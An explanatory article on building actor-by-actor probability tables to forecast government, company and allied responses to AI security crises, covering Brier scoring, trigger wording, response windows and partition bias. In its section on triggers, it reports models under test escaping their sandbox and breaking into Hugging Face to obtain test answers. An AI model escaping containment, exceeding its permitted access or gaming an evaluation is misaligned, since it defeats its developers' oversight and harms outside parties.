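# Actor-by-actor probability tables for forecasting responses to an AI security crisis

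## What an actor-by-actor response table is

An actor-by-actor response table is a forecasting tool for crises. It lists the bodies that would have to make a decision if a stated event happened, the responses open to each, and the probability of each response. People whose plans depend on those decisions need at least a rough forecast of them. An official drafting a contingency plan, for example, has to guess whether AI companies will cooperate, and a company's head of security has to guess whether the government is about to issue an order.

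"AI security crisis" here covers the theft of a model's weights, a break-in by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) into outside computer systems, and the discovery that a model already in use is too dangerous to leave running. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its output. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time.

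*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar boundary in assessing the US government's readiness. The emergencies it considers are an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. All of these leave little time to respond. Slower harms, such as job losses, also call for decisions, but those decisions come over years through ordinary politics, so a table of first responses is of little use for them.

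### One row, taken apart

The row below is invented. Nobody estimated these numbers, and they serve only to show how the parts fit together.

**Invented example.** *Actor:* the US government. *Trigger:* the US government publicly blames a foreign state for stealing a frontier model's weights.

| First binding step within 30 days | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Measures against foreign entities | 50% |
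| An order binding US AI companies | 10% |
| Takeover of a company's operations, or open retaliation | 5% |
| Other | 5% |

The trigger is the event on which every probability in the table is conditional. The actor is a body that makes its own decisions, and its menu is the list of its possible responses. Exactly one option on the menu must occur, so the probabilities sum to 100%. Only the actor's first response counts, so a government that sanctions a foreign company in week one and issues an order to American developers in week three counts once, under measures against foreign entities. The options "none" and "other" cover every outcome not listed elsewhere on the menu.

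A resolution criterion is the rule for deciding afterwards which option occurred. For this row, it would have to define "binding" (a speech is not binding) and specify how to resolve the row if two steps come on the same day. A confidence rating beside the row would show how well supported the probabilities are, whether they are high or low. A full table adds rows for the company that lost the weights, its competitors and allied states, each with its own list of options. The company, for example, might suspend the model, restrict who can use it, or change nothing that outsiders can see.

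A trigger's wording can exclude very similar events. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six China-based AI firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). The technique was distillation, which *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes as capturing a model's outputs and then training a different model. Because distillation copies a model's behavior without taking its weights, the accusation would not have set off the invented trigger, and the US government's response would not count for or against the row.

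### The probability terms

Each number in the row is a conditional probability, written P(A|B), which is the probability of A given that B has happened. In this row, P(measures against foreign entities | public accusation) = 0.50. The 0.50 applies only if the accusation happens, though readers can easily mistake it for a forecast that such measures are coming. If an analyst puts the chance of an accusation over the next year at 4%, the chance of an accusation followed by these measures is 0.04 × 0.50 = 2%.

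The marginal probability of a response is its average probability across the conditions it depends on, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the thieves have already used the model in cyberattacks by the time the accusation is public. If measures against foreign entities have a 65% probability in that case and a 40% probability otherwise, their marginal probability is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 50%, the figure in the row.

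A joint probability is the probability that several responses all occur. Suppose the government has a 50% chance of acting against foreign entities, and the company that lost the weights has a 60% chance of suspending its model, which rises to 70% if the government acts first. The probability of both responses is 0.50 × 0.70 = 35%. Multiplying the two overall probabilities would give 30%, which is correct only if the decisions are independent. Calculating a joint probability therefore requires information that separate rows do not contain.

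Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), from the US Weather Bureau, includes an early check. Across 85 forecasts of rain, it rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or higher. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the highest probabilities were badly overconfident. Nobody can run such a check on a single forecast or response table.

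### The Brier score

Brier's paper also introduced the measure that now carries his name. For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²; a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

For a menu of several options, the same squared difference applies to each option, and the score is their sum. If the US government's first step turns out to be measures against foreign entities, the invented row scores

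(0.3 − 0)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0.05 − 0)² + (0.05 − 0)² = 0.355.

Lower scores are better. The yes/no form runs from 0 to 1 and the several-option form from 0 to 2. Conventions vary, and scores are comparable only within the same one. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* scores a yes/no question as two options, so the same 70% forecast scores 0.18 there. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) halves the sum and reverses the sign.

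A score also needs a baseline for comparison. MacKay suggests a forecaster who gives every option the same probability. With five options, that forecaster scores 0.80 whatever happens. The invented row does better if the outcome is measures against foreign entities (0.355) and slightly better if it is none (0.755). It does much worse if the government issues an order to US companies (1.155) or takes one over (1.255). Where comparable past cases exist, the base rate, meaning the frequency of each outcome in those cases, is a harder baseline to beat.

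The score has survived because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected yes/no score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while rounding up to 100% gives a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

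The Brier score has an odd property when a menu has more than two options. In MacKay's example, a football match ends in a win. A forecast of 50% win, 30% draw and 20% loss gets a better Brier score than one of 55%, 45% and 0%, even though the second gave the actual result a higher probability. This happens because squaring the errors penalizes a forecaster more for putting the remaining probability on one wrong option than for spreading it over several. The logarithmic score avoids this by using only the probability given to the actual result, but its penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. Whichever score is used, a response table should not give any option a probability of exactly 0%.

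### Where the parts come from

The practice of putting numbers on judgments about foreign governments goes back at least to the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. He and a colleague then drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numerical ranges. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of his colleagues resisted what they saw as bogus precision, and his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail", according to a note introducing the republished essay.

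Kent's own position supports response tables less than this story suggests. He separated facts that someone could in principle find out from decisions that a foreign government may not yet have made. He wanted analysts who lacked evidence for odds to write "possible" and give no odds. Most cells in a response table concern decisions that nobody has made yet, but the format still requires a number, with a confidence rating to express the doubt. Whether that rating is an adequate substitute for withholding the odds is debatable.

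The branching structure comes from engineering. An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe in a nuclear reactor, and splits at each later point where a safety function works or fails. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) is an appendix to WASH-1400, which Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016) calls the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. In one of the appendix's illustrations, five functions give 32 possible sequences, and removing the physically impossible ones leaves 12. The appendix warns that the form of the tree does not imply that failures are independent. Multiplying the rows of a response table as if they were independent would be the same mistake.

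The reactor engineers had adapted their trees from decision trees, and dropped the word "decision" because automatic systems did most of the responding. A response table includes decisions again, which makes it considerably less rigorous. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from tests and similar parts, but forecasters have no comparable way to estimate how a president will respond to a new kind of crisis.

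The practice of eliciting numbers from people for these tables descends from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed. Khodyakov (2023) dates the first journal article on it to 1963. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) describes how experts answer questionnaires separately, see an anonymous statistical summary of the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds. In the version in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half has to defend or reconsider it. Opinions usually converge markedly, Dalkey reports, but a panel can converge on a wrong number.

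Forecasting tournaments added a way to check forecasts against outcomes. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, in which five research programs forecast more than 200 questions about world affairs. The organizers ranked the programs by Brier score. The paper argues that "might happen" in ordinary policy debate can mean anything from 10% to 90%, so a forecaster who was wrong can always claim to have been nearly right.

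### What the format promises

There is no standard way to combine these parts, and published tables differ in form. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives probabilities for several routes open to a single actor. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, set crisis scenarios against government capabilities and fill the cells with coarse ratings, deliberately leaving out likelihoods. They point out that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting preparations failed to anticipate the asymptomatic spread of COVID-19. Their objection is mainly to ranking threats by likelihood, and a response table can omit the likelihood of its trigger. But it must include the likelihood of each response, and their objection still has some force against those estimates.

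One benefit of a table is that it requires analysts to list the options. An analyst who fills in the invented row must consider a government takeover of an AI company, even if they give it only 5%. The table also shows where people disagree. Two analysts may both expect "a strong American response" but find that one puts the probability of an order binding US companies at 10% and the other at 40%. They can then argue about that cell, and probably about the president's legal powers, instead of about the crisis in general.

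Someone choosing between courses of action will want a version of the invented row for each one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% chance about whether a particular action would change it, and recommends questions conditional on strategic choices. An ally deciding whether to share intelligence with Washington, for example, would need one row for sharing and another for not sharing.

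The other potential benefit of this format is that its forecasts can be scored. But a row can be scored only if its trigger occurs, and most triggers worth planning for are rare. The few cases with a recorded outcome, such as the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable model, are therefore especially valuable to the method.

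## Defining the triggering event, the actors and their options

Before estimating any probability, an analyst decides which event triggers the responses, which actors the table covers, how long they have to respond, and what each could do. Making these decisions in that order helps because each one limits the next. For example, if the trigger is a public accusation of theft, the company that lost the weights no longer has much choice about whether people learn of the theft.

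### Writing the trigger

The trigger in the invented example was "the US government publicly blames a foreign state for stealing a frontier model's weights". That is good enough for a discussion, but two people could later disagree about whether it had happened. A usable version needs a period and a resolution criterion:

> Between January 1 and December 31, 2027, the US government publicly blames a foreign state for stealing the weights of a frontier model. The White House, a federal department or a federal agency must make the accusation on the record and name the state. Accusations from companies, members of Congress or unnamed officials do not count, and neither do accusations of distillation. The date of the first qualifying statement is day 0.

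A real case shows why the requirement to name a state is needed. On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Axios' story about the memo, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, identifies the accused party as China in the headline, "China-backed actors" in the first sentence, and mostly "China-based actors" in its description of the memo. A China-based actor could be a private company working alone. If the memo had been about stolen weights, forecasters could have argued at length over whether it blamed a state.

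Wording also determined the outcome of a forecast that June. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In the panel's ninth wave, open from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

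Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Institute ruled that the order did not count because the models had already been released, so the question, as worded, stayed open. Anyone who had read the 50% as the chance that a government would restrict a frontier model by 2030 would have counted the order as that event.

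Even this ruling required judgment. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes Fable 5 as public but Mythos as a private deployment for trusted organizations, so a strict reader could argue that the initial *public* release of Mythos had not yet happened when the order came. A good criterion would define "release".

Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's voluntary withholding of Mythos, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and to EU powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint by companies would substitute for state action, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product after its release. The second group's arguments fit the events of June fairly well. The government restricted a model already in use, and on June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small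 group of partners at the government's request.

*Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, has a different scope. It covers both released and unreleased models, but only from those two companies, and it excludes anything a company does voluntarily.

| Event | Wave 9 question | Manifold question |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 order against Anthropic's models | No: already released | No: wrong company |
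| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Undecided when the Institute published | No, if OpenAI was legally free to refuse |
| A US safety order withdraws an OpenAI model already on sale | No | Yes |
| A US safety order stops the launch of a new OpenAI model | Yes | Yes |

Each set of rules suits a different purpose. A company that builds its products on OpenAI's models would care about the third event as much as the fourth, so the Manifold wording suits it better. Someone studying whether governments will license new models needs the Wave 9 wording.

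Accounts differ on whether the government compelled OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Tom's Hardware reported that two White House offices had asked for the staggered release, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public launch without prior approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a White House official's later statement that "no such permission is required or granted". A criterion that depends on legal compulsion should therefore specify what evidence counts, such as a published order or a letter citing a statute, and which account prevails if the company and the government disagree. Manifold's rules accept official statements or two independent news outlets, so they would not settle a dispute between two official statements.

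Triggers in statutes have the same problems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois obliged OpenAI to report this. The laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found room for doubt about each element and concluded that the laws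 arguably did not apply.

They object that nobody can establish deception or increased risk without the information a report would supply. A forecaster should avoid such triggers for the same reason. "An AI model deceives its developer" may never resolve cleanly, while "a developer announces that its model broke into another company's systems" resolves on the day of the announcement. An easy way to test the wording is to write down several near misses, have two colleagues separately judge whether each one counts, and revise the wording if they disagree.

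### Choosing the actors

A body should have its own row if it can make a decision on its own authority, within the period the table covers, that would change what the reader should do. "The government" is often too broad for a single row because it contains several such bodies.

The political scientist Graham Allison made the classic case for looking inside governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He compared three explanations of the crisis. The first treats a government as a single rational actor choosing the best means to its ends. The second treats its actions as the output of large organizations following their routines, and the third treats them as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and influence. An analyst who gives "the US government" a single row relies on the first explanation, which is safe only if the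 internal bargaining would not change the forecast.

An executive order in early June 2026 divided the testing of AI models among several national security bodies and denied the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had pushed for traditional security agencies to take charge, and that the administration then told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Yet a month later, Axios reported, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release. A forecaster who had dropped CAISI from the table after the order would have left out an agency that still mattered.

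The list of federal powers in the next table comes largely from Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for escalating penalties on Chinese laboratories.

| Body | Distinctive power | Precedent or likely occasion |
|---|---|---|
| President | Declare a national emergency and create a sanctions program | A proposed order on foreign misappropriation of AI capabilities |
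| Commerce Department | Restrict exports and blacklist foreign firms | The June 12 order against Anthropic |
| Justice Department | Indict individuals | The 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets |
| Congress | Question officials and companies, pass laws | Members' December 2025 request that the Pentagon label DeepSeek a Chinese military company |
| Courts | Block an order | A company's challenge to that order |
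| States | Sue companies and enforce their own laws | California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 |

Splitting an actor into several rows adds work, because each row needs its own estimates and the analyst has to work out how it depends on the others. For the invented theft, a single row for the US executive branch is defensible if the reader needs to know what the first binding step is but not which department takes it. A lawyer preparing to challenge that step would want separate rows, since Commerce and the president act under different statutes.

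Congress needs a different list of options. Just Security notes that new legislation would take time, while the executive already has usable tools, so a 30-day row for Congress should cover hearings and letters. Courts need their own trigger because they can rule only after somebody sues. Their row might begin "if a company challenges an order in federal court". States belong in the table even when a crisis looks like foreign policy, since California filed the first major lawsuit by a government over the Hugging Face break-in.

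"Allies" is also too broad. The EU powers that the Wave 9 panelists mentioned come from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. France and Germany do not hold that power individually, and the UK is outside the Act. It is better to name one ally, or to give the Commission its own row beside a national government.

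### Setting the response window

The response window is the period in which a response must occur to count. It needs a starting point as well as a length, and the OpenAI break-in shows how much the starting point can matter. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) gives most of these dates. Arnold and Llerena give the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, and the Los Angeles Times reported the lawsuit.

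| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from start of attack |
|---|---|---|
| About July 9 | Models begin escaping the test environment | −2 |
| July 11 | Attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 18 or 19 | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape | 7 or 8 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 10 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

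A one-week window starting with the attack would have closed before OpenAI had found evidence of the escape or could begin to answer for it. July 21 is the natural starting point for government responses because the public didn't know whose models they were until then. Even from that date, a 30-day window would have closed on August 20, almost three months before the lawsuit, so a table with only that window would have recorded no action by California.

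One remedy is to forecast over two windows, such as 30 and 180 days. The forecasts then have to be consistent, so the chance that California sues within 180 days cannot be lower than the chance that it sues within 30, and "no binding step" cannot become more likely as the window lengthens.

The criterion should also specify whether short-lived measures count. The government imposed its restrictions on Fable 5 on June 12, and Anthropic announced that they had been lifted on June 30, 18 days later. "Is an order in force on day 30?" and "Does the government issue an order within 30 days?" would have had opposite answers. Manifold's rules count a restriction even if the government reverses it within 72 hours and the company calls it an error.

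### Listing the options

Forecasters can find an actor's options in its legal powers and in what similar actors have recently done. Legal powers show what is possible, including steps nobody has yet taken. Precedents show which powers officials use in practice, and they also include responses that no statute describes, such as the call to Altman. Crisis exercises can supply other options.

A third approach is to generate options mechanically. Mengesha and colleagues define a government capability as a function applied to a target, so "contain" can be applied to computing power, models, deployment or infrastructure. Going through the combinations is tedious, but it helps avoid a list that only reflects the last crisis. They point out that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios once used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency involved terrorism, which skewed the capabilities derived from them.

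Some options that seem promising are not available in time. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that governments could rarely use those 13 within a crisis's timescale unless they had prepared beforehand. This is weak evidence about any particular capability, but it is still a reason to ask who would carry out each option and under what authority.

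#### The US executive

The simplest measure against a foreign company is to add it to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods and technology. Commerce needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organization is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. It added the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in January 2025. The list's reach is limited, though. Just Security reports that Chinese firms have obtained computing power through cloud services and offshore data centers, and that listed companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

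A president who wanted to go further could declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That would allow sanctions on the individuals involved, a ban on renting computing power to the laboratories, and eventually a freeze on all their dealings with Americans. Prosecutors could also bring indictments, but could rarely enforce them against people in China. In the invented row, all of these belong under "measures against foreign entities".

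The June order against Anthropic is the obvious precedent for "an order binding US AI companies". It also shows that the government may not act only against the thief, because in that case a worry about misuse led to restrictions on an American developer. Nothing in the 2026 cases resembles a government takeover of a company, but the list of options still includes one because it would disrupt so many other plans.

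Analysts tend to underrate the "none" option. After the April accusation, Axios reported that the planned follow-up was to share intelligence with AI companies and help them build defenses. Neither would count as a binding step. The memo also came a month before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions, which can lead a government to accuse without punishing.

#### The affected company

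The company's most visible choice is whether to leave access to the model unchanged, limit it to vetted customers, or suspend it for everyone. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted customers. In June, a government order targeted only some users of Fable 5, but Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not separate US citizens from other users. The list of options should therefore describe what the company does, regardless of what the government intended.

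If a model's weights are stolen, suspending the public version does not affect the stolen copy. A company might still suspend it if it feared that attackers remained inside its systems, or if the stolen weights made the public version easier to attack. An analyst who expects a suspension should be able to say which of these reasons applies.

The invented trigger is a public accusation, so the company has to decide whether to confirm it and how much detail to give. If the trigger were the theft itself, the company's first decision would be whether to disclose it. OpenAI's account of the July break-in was voluntary, and Arnold and Llerena want the law to cover model theft even where no harm has followed, which suggests how much discretion a company now has. The company also decides separately whether to call in the police, sue, or delay the next release. Covino and colleagues list notification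 of law enforcement and affected parties among the matters Congress should question OpenAI about.

#### An allied government

The UK could join a statement blaming the accused state. That would be a modest step beyond the joint warning about AI's cyber risks issued in June 2026 by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence-sharing group that includes the UK and the US. The UK could also impose sanctions, restrict use of the stolen model, or place new security demands on developers operating in the country. It might also share technical findings from its AI Security Institute without announcing it, but a forecast of that could not be scored. If the ally were the EU, the options would include Article 93 and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, confidentiality agreements that let the Commission and member states share information about AI incidents with other countries.

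#### The accused state

The most useful options to list for an accused state are those with serious consequences. Denial is close to certain, so including it would add little. China, if accused, could punish American AI companies, but Just Security notes that they do little business there. Export controls on critical minerals, which Beijing has used before, would hurt more because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and only a small buffer against a long interruption. An accused state might also offer talks, or act against the people named in the accusation to limit the damage.

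Most of these moves would be responses to American sanctions more than to the accusation, so the probabilities in the accused state's row depend heavily on those in the US executive's row.

The four menus might end up like this. Each first step has to come within 30 days of day 0.

| Actor | First step: exactly one occurs | Separate yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| US executive | No binding step; measures against foreign entities; order binding US AI companies; takeover or open retaliation; other | Entity List additions? IEEPA emergency? Indictments? |
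| Affected company | No visible change in access; vetted customers only; full suspension; other | Confirms the theft? Sues? Delays its next release? |
| UK government | No public step; statement blaming the state; British sanctions; binding demands on AI developers; other | Restricts use of the stolen model? |
| Accused state | Nothing beyond statements; mineral export controls; action against US companies; offer of talks; action against those named; other | Detains foreign staff? Suspends existing talks? |

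### Exclusive options and measures that combine

The options in the middle column are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, like those in the invented row, so their probabilities must sum to 100%. The questions in the right-hand column could all be answered yes, so their probabilities have no fixed total.

The Metaculus forecasting question *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* is an example of the second kind. It listed seven possible restrictions. Forecasters gave 89% to denying transfers to some entities, 85% to denying them to up to 99 countries, 10% to denying them to 100 or more, and between 3% and 5% to each of four stricter regimes. These total 202% because a government can deny transfers to some entities and some countries at once. Rescaling the numbers to 100% for a response table would wrongly turn the 89% forecast into 44%.

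Counting only the first binding step makes combinable measures mutually exclusive, but it can miss the most serious ones. The strategy proposed in Just Security starts with the Entity List, moves on to an IEEPA order and ends with full blocking sanctions. A first-step menu would record only the mildest of these. Forecasting the final stage requires a separate yes/no question, with a window long enough for the whole sequence.

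Using both kinds of question also gives the analyst some arithmetic checks. The invented row gives "none" 30%, so the chance of at least one binding step within 30 days is 70%. It follows that:

- no single binding measure can have more than a 70% chance of occurring in that window;
- the separate probabilities of all the binding measures, including whatever falls under "other", must total at least 70%;
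- each measure's yes/no probability must be at least as high as its probability of coming first.

If an analyst assigns a 10% probability to an order binding US companies as a first step, but 8% to such an order at any time in the 30 days, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

If two first steps come on the same day, the simplest way to break the tie is to rank the options in advance and count the higher-ranked one.

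### How the list changes the numbers

A person can assign different probabilities to the same set of possibilities depending on how the options are listed, so the list is part of the measurement.

To explain the effect, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description usually seems more likely. In one comparison, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same event. People judged a hypothesis more likely when it was unpacked into its parts, and less likely when its alternatives were unpacked. Their probabilities for a yes/no pair summed to 100%, but their separate judgments of three or more possibilities summed to more.

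Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the extra detail as a hint from the researcher. They asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of that person's telephone number. The digit was arbitrary, so nobody could read it as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied the form of the problem closest to a response table, in which an expert divides 100% among listed events. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) argues that people start with equal probabilities for every event and then adjust too little. The resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities were divided up, a bias called partition dependence. The first two of the paper's five studies found the bias for separate events and for continuous quantities, the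 next two found that it shrank as people knew more about the subject, and the last also found it among leading experts in decision analysis.

Fox and Clemen also connected it to an older finding about fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how a system can fail. When researchers remove branches from a tree, people shift too little of those branches' probability to the catch-all branch. This is a concern for any menu with an "other" line, because people give that line only one line's share of attention, however many possibilities it covers.

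A question's wording can suggest a partition even without a list. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, one group estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes, and their answers tended toward one half. Another group estimated the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes, and their answers tended toward one seventh. A similar change of wording in a question about a job applicant moved the median from 40% to 23%, even though the participants had read part of a recommendation letter.

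These studies were small, with 73 people answering the job question. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans recruited online. They found the effect again, but weaker, in most of the probability judgments, including the one about the applicant. It did not appear consistently in one of the original questions or in a study where people chose between bets. Ding and Feldman describe it as more dependent on context than they had expected. The direction of the bias is fairly well established, but its size in a panel of AI policy experts is unknown.

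A worked example shows what it could do. The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% of the weight to true beliefs and 40% to an even spread, and truly believes that an order binding US AI companies has a 10% chance. With five options on the menu, the forecaster reports

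0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1/5 = 6% + 8% = 14%.

Now suppose the analyst replaces that line with three: an order limiting who may use a model, an order suspending it, and an order imposing security rules. The menu has seven lines, three of which describe the same option as before. Together they receive

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 3/7 = 6% + 17% = 23%.

The forecaster has learned nothing in between. The whole row changes like this if the true beliefs are the figures in the invented example:

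| Option | True belief | Reported, five lines | Reported, seven lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% | 24% |
| Measures against foreign entities | 50% | 38% | 36% |
| Order binding US AI companies | 10% | 14% | 23% (three lines) |
| Takeover or open retaliation | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Other | 5% | 11% | 9% |

The five-line column more than doubles the probability given to a takeover, even though it contains no suspicious splitting. Rare and dramatic options gain the most, proportionally, from being listed, and a list of possible responses to a crisis contains many of them. An analyst who includes a takeover so that nobody forgets it should expect forecasters to overestimate its probability somewhat.

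Asking in stages does not solve this. If the forecaster first estimates only whether there will be any binding step, the menu has two lines, and a true belief of 30% in "none" becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 1/2 = 38%, compared with 26% on the five-line menu. There may be no neutral list. *How Many Alternatives?* notes that in many practical situations the list of possible outcomes is open to dispute or incomplete, and the list of responses to a new kind of crisis is both.

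Numerical ranges have the same problem. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) gives the example of a stock index. People asked whether it will finish the year below or above 7,000 should give "above" a much higher probability than people who also see a separate option for 6,500 to 7,000. The choice of cut-off points will similarly affect forecasts of how long a company's suspended model stays offline.

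An analyst can keep the lines roughly equal in breadth, fix the list of options before collecting any numbers, and bring in forecasters who know the subject. For an important row, two groups can forecast from different lists. In the example, splitting the option raised its share of the lines from 1/5 to 3/7, or by 23 percentage points, and raised its reported probability by about 9 points. Dividing 9 by 23 gives a weight of about 40% on the even spread, and removing that from the 14% recovers the original 10%. With real groups the correction would be much rougher, because it assumes that both hold the same beliefs and are influenced by the list to the same degree. A large gap between their numbers would still be a good reason not to trust either one.

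## Getting the probabilities from base rates, experts and forecasters

Once the analyst has fixed the trigger, the actor and the menu, they can fill in a row. A sensible order is to find out how often similar actors chose each option in the past, adjust for what is different this time, collect independent estimates from several people, let them discuss and revise, and then combine the results.

### Base rates from past cyber operations

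Governments have almost no history of responding to stolen AI models, so the closest usable record is how they have responded to foreign cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, launched a tracker with nearly 200 state-sponsored incidents going back to 2005, and noted that states had begun to respond with sanctions and criminal charges. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a larger academic database, sorts responses into official policy, unofficial policy, criminal proceedings, technical disclosure and operational action.

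*2024 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp) uses EuRepoC to count political responses to operations against EU targets from 2022 to 2024. Governments responded to 19.4% of operations in the lowest intensity category, 25.5% in the next, and 33.3% in category 6, at the high end. Medium-intensity operations drew fewer responses, partly because governments tend to tackle a problem like ransomware as a whole. The 33.3% is based on few cases. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that only 18 operations against EU targets reached intensity 5 or 6 in 2024.

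The invented row needs the share of public accusations that were followed by a binding measure within 30 days, which an analyst would have to count from EuRepoC's individual entries. Using the 33.3% instead would put "none" at about 67%, but EuRepoC's political responses include protest notes and statements by officials, which aren't binding, and would include the public accusation in the invented trigger itself. Its operations also include many that no government ever blamed on anyone.

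The base rate also depends on whether the count starts at the break-in or at the public accusation. Russian military intelligence broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020, and Estonia publicly blamed it in September 2024. On the same day, Estonian prosecutors announced an arrest warrant for three officers and the United States unsealed charges against six people. These criminal charges came almost four years after the break-in but on day 0 of the accusation. EU sanctions on the three officers followed in January 2025, more than four months after the accusation and well outside a 30-day window. Governments may hold back an accusation until they have something to announce with it, so a binding step is probably more likely in the month after an accusation than in the month after a theft.

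Public attribution also matters more for some responses than for others. Bund and colleagues found that 27.5% of EU member states' political responses came without an earlier public attribution, but all four EU sanctions packages adopted by 2024 followed one.

#### How the records mislead

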